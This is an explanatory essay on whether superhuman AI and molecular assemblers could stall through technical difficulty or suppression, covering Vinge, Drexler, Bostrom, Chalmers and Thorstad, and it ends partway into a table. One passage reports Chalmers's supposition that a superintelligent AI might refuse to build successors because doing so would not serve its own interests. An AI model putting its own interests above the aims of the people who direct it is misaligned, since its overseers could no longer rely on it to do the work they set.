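# Whether AI and nanotechnology could stall because they are too hard to build or because they are suppressed

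## The argument and the two technologies it concerns

Forecasts of radical technological change have long rested on two inventions. One is artificial intelligence (AI) that outdoes people at intellectual work. The other is molecular nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of objects by placing molecules in chosen positions. Around 2000, a number of scientists and writers expected one or both within a few decades, and expected them to change human life beyond recognition. Progress might instead stall, either because the inventions were much harder to build than enthusiasts supposed or because other people stopped them through law, violence or public pressure.

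Damien Broderick, an Australian science-fiction writer and critic, raised both possibilities in "Tearing Toward the Spike", a paper he gave in 2000 and published online in 2001. "The Spike" is his name for a coming surge of technological change, which would look like a spike on a graph of progress against time. The paper catalogues possible futures, including some in which a catastrophe comes first and others in which the Spike arrives by various routes. Under the heading "No Spike, steady as she goes", Broderick considered how civilisation might carry on with neither a catastrophe nor a Spike.

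AI might prove intractable. Broderick also allowed that computers might reach human-level intelligence and then stop improving. Nanotechnology might get no further than micro-machines, which are tiny but still enormous next to a molecule. Or states might suppress a feasible technology by banning assemblers, which build things molecule by molecule, and imprisoning or killing their inventors. Suppression differs from the other possibilities because it prevents work that could have succeeded.

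### Advanced AI and the singularity

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it can only play chess. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human.

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good gave a reason to expect the second soon after the first. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such work would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century.

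The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made Good's reasoning famous. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) supports it by comparing people with animals. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because each change has to be tested in the world. People can imagine a course of action and reject it without trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such mental trials at much higher speed would surpass people as people surpassed animals. The technological singularity is the period that follows, when greater-than-human intelligence drives change so fast that nobody can foresee what lies beyond it.

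Vinge saw AI as only one of several routes to superhuman intelligence. Large computer networks might "wake up", people might become superhuman through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the brain directly. He insisted that superhuman intelligence was essential, and wrote that without it people would get a glut of technical riches and never properly absorb them.

The word "singularity" covers several claims, and some could be true without the others. Progress might become very fast without any mind smarter than a human one, and smarter minds might appear while much about the future stays predictable. Progress could also stall partway. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind, and he doubted that a thousand years of thinking would give a dog any human insight. If AI research reached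 only the weak form, the world would change a great deal, but Vinge's singularity in its full sense might still not come.

### Molecular assemblers

A molecular assembler is a proposed nanoscale machine that builds products by guiding chemical reactions at exact positions. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, about the width of a few atoms.) The American engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two later advocates, reproduce his description of an assembler in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. In it, a device reads instructions from a tape and moves a tiny arm. Conveyors bring in molecules, some as fuel for the motors and some as building material. The arm carries each group of atoms to the unfinished object, where the group bonds on contact. Drexler expected the work to go quickly, since a fast enzyme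 already processes almost a million molecules a second without conveyors.

In MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (1997), the computer scientist Merkle described an arm that would be about 100 nanometres long, compared with some 8,000 for the width of a red blood cell. It would contain a few million atoms and roughly 100 moving parts. To build in diamond, it would pull a hydrogen atom off a chosen spot on the surface, leaving that spot reactive, and then place carbon there. Making or breaking bonds by mechanical positioning is called mechanosynthesis, and chemists have disputed whether it could ever work as a method of manufacture. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduced one such dispute, between Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley.

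The economic promise of assemblers came from their ability to copy themselves. Merkle observed that a potato is intricate molecular machinery but costs very little, because potatoes make more potatoes. An assembler that could build another assembler would be cheap for the same reason. He estimated that a copy might take a few hundred million operations, so an assembler would have to complete each one in a fraction of a millisecond to copy itself in about a day. If the number of assemblers doubled every day, one would become about a billion in a month.

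Advocates later moved away from the image of free-floating swarms. *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, from the Foresight Institute, an American organisation that promotes nanotechnology, describes microscopic self-copying assemblers as an early idea that turned out to be far from the most efficient design. It describes their replacement, the nanofactory, as a desktop-scale machine that would make complex products, such as a laptop with a billion processors.

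The nanotechnology discussed here differs from the consumer products sold under that name. In *Why you should care about molecular nanotechnology*, Merkle complained that the label had spread to stain-resistant trousers and suntan lotion. He wanted to reserve it for arranging atoms economically in most of the ways that physical law permits. A boom in nanoscale coatings is not evidence of progress towards an assembler.

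### Why forecasters tied the two together

Computer hardware linked the two technologies. Vinge based his expectation of superhuman intelligence largely on the steady improvement of computers, much of which came from shrinking their parts. Merkle wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that lithography, the process of printing circuits onto silicon with light, appeared to face fundamental limits that would end this shrinking. To keep up the pace, the industry would need a new way of making chips in about a decade. Researchers had already suggested logic elements of fewer than 1,000 atoms, but every atom had to be in exactly the right place, and only something like an assembler could put it there. The result would be a computer the size of a sugar cube that carried out a billion billion instructions a second, a billion times as many as a desktop machine of 1997.

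Assemblers would build the computers on which AI would run, and AI would in turn design the assemblers and their products. An assembler follows instructions that somebody has to write. Merkle put the designs proposed at the time for a diamond-building assembler at hundreds of millions or billions of atoms, with none out of place. Designing the products, such as medical devices or aircraft, to the same precision would be a colossal engineering job, and forecasters looked to AI to do it.

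How much this matters for a stall depends on whether each invention merely helps the other or needs it. If either one would soon bring the other about, a stall requires both to fail. If each has an even chance of failing and the two failures are unrelated, the chance of a stall is then one in four. If each invention needs the other, one failure is enough, so the same assumptions give a three in four chance. Merkle's point about lithography is some evidence of need, at least for the hardware. The two failures are also probably related, since a government frightened enough to ban one invention might well ban both.

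Superintelligence could transform the world quickly even without assemblers, because so much of what people do is intellectual work. If assemblers arrived without superintelligence, human engineers would still have to do all the design work. Progress would be fast by present standards, but people would still be able to understand it.

### The forecasts of the time

Broderick wrote when many people were predicting dates for these inventions. In 1995, Drexler predicted that the molecular assembler would arrive in 2015. He had said in 1993 that devices would shrink to molecular dimensions around that year, according to an archive of predictions at Elon University. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected more gradual progress. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that by 2010 robots would have roughly the mental abilities of a lizard, enough to vacuum and take out the rubbish.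 In *Robot* (1999), he predicted that machines would reach human level in 2040 and surpass people in 2050. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), expected a thousand-dollar computer to match the brain's raw processing capacity by about 2019, and machines to pass for human in conversation by 2029.

Peter Cochrane was head of research at the British telecommunications company BT. His office there kept a calendar of technology forecasts, according to AFCEA, an association for communications and electronics professionals. In *A Glimpse of the Future (a web of unnatural laws)*, from the Society for Computers and Law, he predicted a laptop a thousand times as powerful in ten years and a million times as powerful in twenty. He called the first figure certain, because the technology was already on the laboratory bench, and the second almost certain.

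Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American writer on AI, gave the earliest date. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed to reach the singularity by building a "seed AI", a program that would improve itself until it was smarter than any human.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |
| Drexler | 1995 | Molecular assembler | 2015 |
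| Merkle | 1997 | Molecular manufacturing, if computing kept to its trend | About 2010 or 2020 |
| Cochrane | 1990s | Laptop a million times as powerful | Twenty years later |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Machines that pass for human in conversation | 2029 |
| Moravec | 1999 | Human-level machines, then superior ones | 2040, then 2050 |
| Yudkowsky | 2000 | Smarter-than-human AI | Target of 2010, preferably 2005 |

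The seven answers address different questions. Vinge said he would be surprised by a date outside his range, and he stood by that range seventeen years later in *The Technological Singularity* (2010). Merkle's answer to "how long?" was "I don't know". His dates show when computing would need molecular manufacturing, not when anyone would have it. Yudkowsky said he was describing how to change the future, not projecting it, and when he announced the plan on 1 January 2000, he made even the 2010 target conditional on an early start.

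The forecasts were also not independent, because Vinge, Merkle, Cochrane, Kurzweil and Moravec all relied on the same long run of improvement in computers. Their rough agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, since a break in that trend would have undermined most of the forecasts at once. AI and nanotechnology have since fared very differently.

### Broderick's verdict

Broderick thought a stall was unlikely unless somebody forced one. He argued that when one technique is exhausted, a new one replaces it, and that profit and curiosity keep people searching for the replacement.

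Computing is the best evidence for this. Merkle traced fifty years of falling size and cost through electromechanical relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Anyone who had studied only the vacuum tube would have wrongly predicted that progress would stop. But each of those devices replaced something that could already compute. Nobody had built an assembler of any kind, so nanotechnology had no working technique to replace, and repeated success in one industry is weak evidence that a first success will come in another.

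The appeal to profit and curiosity also leaves out the possibility of neglect. Merkle, a keen advocate of nanotechnology, rejected the idea that it would arrive on a fixed schedule. He thought it would come sooner if researchers pursued it systematically and take much longer if they ignored it. Such neglect is neither technical difficulty nor suppression. Profit also depends on customers, and the Australian philosopher Russell Blackford objected that the demand might not exist.

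Broderick and Vinge disagree about whether force could prevent the singularity. Vinge accepted that the singularity might prove technically impossible. The Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007) summarises a talk he gave that year, in which he sketched an "Age of Failed Dreams" where software never catches up with hardware. But he did not accept that anyone could prevent a singularity that was possible. He argued in 1993 that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Broderick took the prospect of states jailing or killing inventors more seriously. Vinge's argument is strong against a ban in one country but weaker against one that all the leading powers want and enforce, so the disagreement depends on whether such a ban could ever come about and last.

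The remaining questions are how likely technical difficulty and suppression each are, and how anyone could tell which was responsible if progress stopped. The second is hard to answer because assemblers would be absent whether they were impossible to build or governments had locked up everyone who could build one. Governments that had suppressed the technology would also have good reason to claim it was impossible. Vinge tried to imagine the symptoms of a singularity that was never going to happen, such as a levelling-off in computer hardware, but an effective ban on research could have the same effect.

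## What it would mean for progress to stall

A stall is a lasting stop or sharp slowdown in progress towards a technology, whatever its cause. People often confuse four kinds of stall: the technology may arrive years or decades late, AI may reach about human level and improve no further, one technology may fail while others advance, or progress may halt permanently. Evidence for one may not be evidence for another. For example, Drexler gave 2015 as the date for the molecular assembler, and the year passed without one. This proves a delay, but not that assemblers will never come.

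### Four kinds of stall

Of the ways progress could stall, a delay requires the least. The work may need more steps than forecasters expected, or a government may impose a ban that its successor repeals. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) pointed out that if people can manage each step, a long series of hard steps is a reason to expect a technology to arrive late rather than never. He asked sceptics to decide whether they doubt that a technology is feasible or only that it will arrive soon. Someone who rules it out for the next 50 years may not want to rule it out for the next 10,000.

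In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) expected a delay of this sort. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

A deliberate delay can become permanent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares three ways of pausing AI development. A leading developer might slow down, using up its lead, but that pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, and is more likely to outlast its purpose if it grows out of a political movement that stigmatises superintelligence. A tightly enforced international prohibition carries an even greater risk of becoming permanent, because AI development could not continue elsewhere. A delay could become permanent without anyone choosing that outcome, if each generation of the people who control when superintelligence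 arrives is healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. Bostrom thought competition would probably prevent this unless a single actor or an international body controlled the timing.

For AI to level off at about human level, one of the possibilities Broderick listed, research would have to succeed all the way up to human ability and then fail just beyond it, which would be an odd coincidence. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently brought people close to the upper limit of intelligence. However, the method used to build AI might impose its own limit. One such method is brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. Improving an emulation only makes it a more faithful copy of the same brain, so the method does not by itself lead beyond human level. Chalmers expected machine learning and artificial evolution,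 which breeds programs by variation and selection, to leave more room for improvement.

AI that levelled off in this way could still change the world enormously. Bostrom observed that copying an emulated mind might take minutes or hours, and that such minds might run thousands or millions of times faster than a brain. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers imagined a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Vinge would have called this weak superhumanity. For the world to carry on much as before, something would also have to limit the speed and number of the machines. For example, they might remain too expensive to run in large numbers.

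An obstacle specific to one technology is enough to stop it. Chemists might find that mechanosynthesis does not work as a method of manufacture, but AI research would continue. A ban on large computers could stop AI while chemists continued their work.

A permanent halt is the most demanding kind of stall, because every attempt to build the technology must fail, or someone must prevent it, for as long as civilisation lasts. Bostrom distinguished two versions. In the first, the human condition stays roughly as it is now. He found this implausible because it would mean that humanity had reached its final condition during a time of exceptionally rapid change. If the world economy kept growing as it had in the half-century before he wrote, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost fifty times richer by 2100. In the second, technology advances well beyond its present level and then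 levels off before it changes the human condition fundamentally. This version is easier to believe, but people living through its first century would still see considerable change.

### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom thought a permanent halt unlikely even in the second version, partly because of his technological completion conjecture. He proposed that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". The EA Forum wiki entry *Technological completion conjecture* gives a looser version that covers every technological capability the laws of physics allow, including unimportant ones.

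The claim also concerns capabilities, not particular machines. In nanotechnology, the capability is cheap manufacture with atomic precision. People might achieve this with redesigned enzymes, for example, without ever building the arm and conveyors that Drexler described. A society that learned to build assemblers and then locked them away would not be a counterexample, because the claim is about obtaining a capability, not using it.

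Bostrom makes this conjecture because he thinks research priorities affect the order in which capabilities arrive more than they affect which ones eventually arrive. If funders neglect a technology, researchers may still reach the same capability by an indirect route, or instruments and general understanding may improve so much that a tiny effort succeeds where a large one would once have failed.

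Bostrom named two ways in which the conjecture could be false:

- A capability might be possible, in that it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints, but so difficult to develop that it stays out of reach after an indefinitely long effort.
- People could have developed the necessary technology but never do, even though research in general continues.

The first is technical difficulty in its most extreme form. The second covers both suppression and permanent neglect. Bostrom's point about neglect also implies that suppressing one technology should get harder as all the others advance. If general progress makes a banned technology steadily easier to build, the authorities have to stop ever smaller groups using ever cheaper equipment. A ban that could stop a national laboratory in one decade might not stop a few people in a workshop a century later.

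A third possibility is that all research effectively ceases, because of a catastrophe or because the whole world gives it up. The conjecture would still be true, since it applies only while research continues. A permanent ban on AI alone would refute it, because other research would go on.

The conjecture has no deadline, so no failure by a particular date could refute it. A person could accept it and still expect no assembler for a thousand years. Because it is an argument only against permanent halts, predicting progress over the next fifty years requires looking at the obstacles themselves.

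### Kinds of obstacle

To classify the obstacles to superintelligence, Chalmers set out the case for it in three steps. In this argument, people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human within centuries. AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades, and superintelligence within decades of that. Chalmers described superintelligence as being as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. Each step carries the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, whether people or machines, from exercising their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers kept this definition narrow because, if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity, the argument would establish only that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

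The final step depends on a loop like the one Good described, in which an ability is used to increase itself. Programming is a plausible candidate, because a better programmer might write a program that programs better still. Structural obstacles are reasons such a loop would never start or would gradually stop. Intelligence might have a ceiling near the human level, people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or each improvement might lead to a smaller one.

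Correlation obstacles arise when the self-improvement loop works, but improving one ability does not improve other important ones. Programs might become superb at writing programs but get no better at science or making peace. Manifestation obstacles arise when the capacity exists but nobody uses it. Chalmers divided these into situational defeaters, such as disasters and resource shortages, and motivational defeaters, which include disinclination and active prevention by legal, financial or military means.

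The causes of a stall in AI fit into this scheme as follows.

| Cause of the stall | Class of obstacle | Difficulty or suppression |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot build AI more intelligent than themselves | Structural | Difficulty |
| Each improvement in AI leads to a smaller one | Structural | Difficulty |
| AI excels at programming but not at science | Correlation | Difficulty |
| Energy or materials run short | Manifestation: situational | Difficulty |
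| War destroys the capacity for research | Manifestation: situational | Neither |
| Laws or violence stop researchers | Manifestation: motivational | Suppression |
| Funders and customers lose interest | Manifestation: motivational | Neither |

Some of these placements are debatable. Chalmers admitted that the line between circumstances that block a capacity and circumstances that mean it never existed is blurry, and gave resource limits as an example. Calling an inventor's imprisonment "motivational" is also odd, since the inventor may be as motivated as ever. The label makes sense only if humanity as a whole is the one deciding. Machines' motives could also stall progress. Chalmers suggested that AI more intelligent than people might decline to create successors, either because its designers had made it reluctant or because it saw that successors would not be in its interests. AI could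 therefore level off somewhat above human level without reaching any technical limit.

The scheme does not cover assemblers directly, because they involve no loop of growing intelligence. But its underlying distinction between lacking a capacity and not using it also applies to them. People lack the capacity to build assemblers if mechanosynthesis cannot work as a method of manufacture. If it can work but states ban it, people have or could acquire the capacity but do not use it.

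Chalmers knew of no decisive argument against any of these obstacles, but he thought manifestation obstacles were the most serious and motivational defeaters the most likely. His best guess was that if superintelligence never arrives, it will be because people or machines chose not to create it. He also considered it far from obvious that there would be any defeaters, or that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he discussed the matter with cadets and staff at the US Military Academy at West Point, the consensus was that their government would not try to prevent AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

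Chalmers's ranking depends on his proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is false, structural obstacles become much more serious. Chalmers later wrote that the prospects for a full-blown singularity might depend largely on whether the thesis is true, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his paper had concentrated on it.

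In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) emphasized structural obstacles. He granted for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubted that its intelligence would then grow fast enough for long enough to far exceed ours, partly because good ideas become harder to find. Fast growth often slows down. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 implied an infinite population by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

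Thorstad's doubts support a delay more than a halt. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Growth that slow would be nothing like an explosion, but it would still eventually make machines far more intelligent than people.

### The argument for a permanent stall

Someone who believes that the Spike will never come needs an argument of roughly this form:

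1. Change as radical as the forecasters expected requires advanced AI, molecular nanotechnology or some other technology of comparable power.
2. AI will never reach human level, or it will level off there without transforming the world through sheer speed and numbers.
3. Nobody will ever build molecular assemblers or anything else that does the same work.
4. No other technology, such as biotechnology, will bring about the change instead.
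5. Therefore, the change will never come.

One premise could be true because of difficulty and another because of suppression. The word "never" in premises 2 to 4 makes the stall permanent. If "not this century" replaced it throughout, the argument would support only a delay. If only one of premises 2 and 3 is true, only one technology is lost.

Premise 4 receives the least attention and may be the weakest. Bostrom argued that complexity could explain a permanent plateau only if it blocked every technology that could transform the human condition, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, and he thought that unlikely. Each field also has several possible routes. Chalmers listed brain emulation, artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning as ways to build AI, and doubted only direct programming. He also considered enhancing human brains by genetic, surgical or other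 means.

How far biotechnology can replace the others depends on what counts as radical change in premise 1. Bostrom calculated that a person who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live about a thousand years. Lives of that length would change the human condition profoundly, but they would not be Vinge's singularity, which requires greater-than-human intelligence. Enhanced brains might supply that intelligence, although Chalmers suspected that enhancement that kept a biological core would be at best a first stage. Premise 4 is therefore easier to defend when radical change means something more dramatic, because fewer technologies can bring it about.

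Progress would stall only if every route failed, which is harder to explain by difficulty than by suppression. The chemistry of assemblers, the biology of ageing and the design of learning algorithms are largely separate problems, so failure in one does little to cause failure in the others. A sufficiently powerful and hostile authority could stop work on all of them at once, but it would have to act everywhere and indefinitely.

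### A worked example

The chance of a stall depends heavily on whether a stall means that both technologies fail to arrive or that at least one does. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 per cent chance that advanced AI never arrives and a 60 per cent chance that assemblers never do. If the two failures are independent, the chance that both occur is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 per cent. The chance that at least one occurs is 68 per cent, and most of that is the case in which AI arrives and assemblers do not.

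Now suppose that AI would help build assemblers, so that the chance they fail is 30 per cent if advanced AI arrives and 60 per cent if it never does. AI programs already help chemists design proteins, though helping with assemblers would be a much larger task. The last column of the table keeps these figures and adds a 5 per cent chance that a permanent worldwide ban stops both technologies.

| Outcome | Independent | AI helps build assemblers | AI helps, and a ban on both is possible |
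|---|---|---|---|
| Both arrive | 32% | 56% | 53% |
| Only AI arrives | 48% | 24% | 23% |
| Only assemblers arrive | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Neither arrives | 12% | 12% | 16% |

AI's help halves the chance of getting AI without assemblers but doesn't change the chance of getting neither, because AI can help only if it arrives, and then progress has not completely stalled. A correlation obstacle would remove this benefit, since AI that was brilliant at programming but poor at chemistry would not improve the odds of getting assemblers.

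The result also depends on whether the original 60 per cent was an overall figure that already allowed for help from AI. If it was, the chance of failure without AI must be higher. It might be 80 per cent without AI and 55 per cent with it, which averages out at 60 per cent. The chance of getting neither technology is then 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 per cent, even without a ban. A forecaster who multiplies the overall figures for the two technologies will therefore underestimate the risk of a complete stall.

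Biotechnology lowers that risk. If it has an even chance of failing to transform the world, independently of the other two technologies, the original 12 per cent falls to 6 per cent. Adding a 5 per cent chance of a permanent ban on all three raises the total to nearly 11 per cent, with the ban accounting for almost half. Each further independent technology would reduce the chance that all of them prove too hard to build, but the chance of a ban covering all of them would stay at 5 per cent.

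## How a technology can be too hard to build

A technology can be too hard to build in several ways. Some difficulties would stop it for good, while others would only delay it or make it more expensive. These difficulties also look different to researchers.

| Kind of difficulty | What researchers would see | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Physical impossibility | Every design fails, whatever anyone spends | Permanent halt |
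| Long chain of solvable steps | Problems give way one at a time, later than planned | Delay |
| Complexity barrier | Parts work separately but the whole does not | Permanent halt, unless somebody finds a simpler design |
| Diminishing returns | Each improvement takes more effort than the last | Slowdown, and sometimes a ceiling |
| Resource limit | Known methods work but cost too much on the necessary scale | Stall that lasts until supplies grow or methods use less |

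### Physical impossibility

If the laws of nature rule out a machine, no amount of money or talent will produce it. Human-level AI is hard to rule out this way, because human-level intelligence already exists. Chalmers argued that evolution produced it without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. A sceptic could answer that evolution needed extraordinary luck, or a history too complicated to repeat.

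The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that no computer program could reproduce human thought. Chalmers replied that AI need not be a conventional program. If the brain relies on unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers could try to build machines that use them too. A more serious obstacle would be a non-physical mind that helps control behaviour. Chalmers saw little evidence for one, though he did not consider the matter settled.

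There is no such example in nature of a superintelligence or of Drexler's assembler. Living cells build things from molecules, but not with a programmable arm that places carbon atoms on diamond, and Smalley denied that chemistry would allow such a machine. To judge machines that nobody can yet build, Bostrom recommended what Drexler called "theoretical applied science", which uses established physical laws and computer simulation to work out whether a design is possible. He acknowledged that this method does not always give a definite answer. Also, calculating that a finished machine would be stable does not show that anyone could make it.

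### Long chains and complexity barriers

Bostrom's argument that a long series of hard steps causes only delay assumes that people can manage every step. That assumption becomes less safe as the series gets longer. If a project needs 100 steps, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of being possible, the chance that all of them are possible is only 37 per cent. If each step instead has two independent solutions, each with a 99 per cent chance of being possible, the chance that every step is possible rises to 99 per cent.

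A complexity barrier is a difficulty that people cannot divide into manageable steps. According to Bostrom, a system would create one if it were enormously complex and intolerant of error, and if engineers could not build it by trial and error or by assembling parts they had tested separately.

Separate testing matters for a diamond-building assembler because the designs have up to billions of atoms, with none out of place. Suppose a machine misplaces one atom in a million. A product of a billion atoms would contain about a thousand errors, and the chance of a perfect one would be practically zero. If the machine instead built the product from a thousand blocks of a million atoms each, about 37 per cent of the blocks would be perfect. It could test every block and throw away the faulty ones, and each good block would take fewer than three attempts on average. This would make the job practical,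 but only if the tests can detect a single misplaced atom and joining the blocks adds no new errors.

Bostrom cited two writers on complexity. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that adding safeguards to a complicated system can easily make it more dangerous, because each safeguard brings new parts that may interact in ways nobody foresaw. Extra guards at a site, for example, give an attacker more people to recruit. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that software development had run into a complexity barrier. Bostrom also mentioned an informal argument of this kind against molecular manufacturing.

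Perrow's argument suggests that advanced technologies may be dangerous, but it is a weak reason to expect a stall, since a system has to exist before it can have accidents. Lanier's argument applies best to programs that people write line by line. Machine learning adjusts a program by trial and error until it makes fewer mistakes, so nobody has to design every part correctly in advance.

Bostrom thought that all these arguments had problems, and that even a sound one would have to rule out every route to radical change. He also considered whether society might become too complex to advance further. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter had argued that past societies collapsed because added complexity brought them smaller and smaller returns. But Bostrom was not sure that the technologies in question would require a much more complex society than the present one.

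### Diminishing returns

An intelligence explosion requires each generation of machines to improve enough on the last. Chalmers considered how this might fail. Suppose the first machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers, the second is 5 per cent more intelligent than the first, the third gains 2.5 per cent, and the gain continues to halve. The total improvement is then

1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21.

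Every machine is better than the one before, but none ever exceeds the original designers' intelligence by more than about 21 per cent. If the gain stayed at 10 per cent each generation, intelligence would more than double in eight generations and increase a hundredfold in 49.

Shrinking gains create a ceiling only if they shrink quickly enough. If successive generations gained 10 per cent, then a half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on, intelligence would have no ceiling, although it would take more than 600 generations to double.

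Chalmers needs his proportionality thesis to rule out both kinds of failure. Suppose people score 100 on some scale of intelligence and can design a machine that scores 110. That machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than people, so according to the thesis it can design a machine at least 10 per cent better than any that people can design, with a score of at least 121. The next machine scores at least 133. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

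Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, with an average person. He suggested that a fairly small difference in design ability meant Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad objected that this example comes from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and is weak evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. He also thought that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design intelligent machines.

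Chalmers's case rests only partly on the thesis. He argued that even if returns diminish, a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects as an explosion.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how returns to research have changed in practice. They treated growth as the product of two quantities:

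growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers.

Research productivity is the percentage growth that a given amount of research effort produces. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort as the effective number of researchers, estimated by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. The paper compares this effort with the growth it produced in various industries, products and firms. For the US economy as a whole, it uses growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that economists cannot explain by the amount of labour and capital.

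Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. They found that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips had halved about once a decade. Across the US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. To keep the economy growing at a constant rate, the country would have to double its research effort about every 13 years.

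Progress continued despite falling research productivity because effort grew. Chip density kept growing at the same rate because there were 18 times as many researchers, each producing an eighteenth as much growth. If the number of researchers had stopped rising, progress would have slowed but not stopped. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity fell by roughly an eighth with each doubling. With a constant number of researchers, each doubling would have taken about 14 per cent longer than the one before, and ten doublings would have taken about 39 years instead of 20.

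Chalmers's halving series and the falling research productivity in chips both show diminishing returns, but only the series implies a ceiling. Physical limits may still impose one on chips.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short notice from an American economics think tank, questioned whether ideas are getting harder to find. They are if the benchmark is a constant percentage growth rate, but the notice asked why that should be the benchmark. The best chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so doubling the count meant adding 3,500 transistors in 1972 and would have meant adding 114 billion in 2022. Measured by transistors added, each researcher achieves far more than before. The percentage benchmark is the right one for judging whether growth can accelerate, but it overstates the risk that progress will stop.

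### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad used these findings to argue against the singularity hypothesis, which he defined as the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argued that such an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence.

Thorstad compared research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The easy fish are caught first, and those that remain are deeper and more cautious. In the 1950s, for example, American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but in the 2000s they approved less than one. Thorstad argued that using machines as researchers would not solve this problem, because easy discoveries become scarce no matter who does the research.

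Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt. If only nine-tenths of the work in a process can go faster, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Thorstad also argued that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear improvements in performance.

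Thorstad then examined the model of an intelligence explosion in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In this model, intelligence increases a thousandfold in just under 18 months, because improvement gets easier as AI becomes more intelligent. Bostrom based that assumption on the idea that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But the effort behind Moore's law had risen 18-fold, so the history of chips suggests that improvement gets harder.

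### What changes if machines do the research

The most important reply to Thorstad accepts that ideas get harder to find. Riley Harris summarised the paper on the EA Forum, a discussion website, where one commenter pointed out that standard models of economic growth include strong diminishing returns. Growth still accelerates in these models if AI can do most human work and people can use the resulting wealth to make more AI workers. Another commenter answered that Thorstad never called diminishing returns a decisive obstacle, only a reason to demand a strong argument.

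Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the mathematics behind this reply. It starts from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers partly duplicating one another's work when they work at the same time. The exponent β is greater than zero and makes progress harder as technology advances, just as the fish in Thorstad's pond become harder to catch.

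Now suppose that AI does all the research, and let A be the efficiency with which the AI uses computing power. The amount of research labour is then C × A, where C is the available computing power. Substituting this for L gives

rate of progress = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

Better AI now slows progress by using up the easy discoveries and speeds it up by increasing the research workforce. If C stays constant, the net effect depends on the exponent r = 1 + λ − β. When λ is greater than β, r is greater than 1 and progress accelerates, because the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. Bostrom had stated the same condition in words, writing that a singularity could happen only if intelligence grew faster than the difficulty of each further improvement.

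The following table shows how much this matters. It assumes that β is 0.5 and that the first doubling of A takes one year.

| Who does the research | r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
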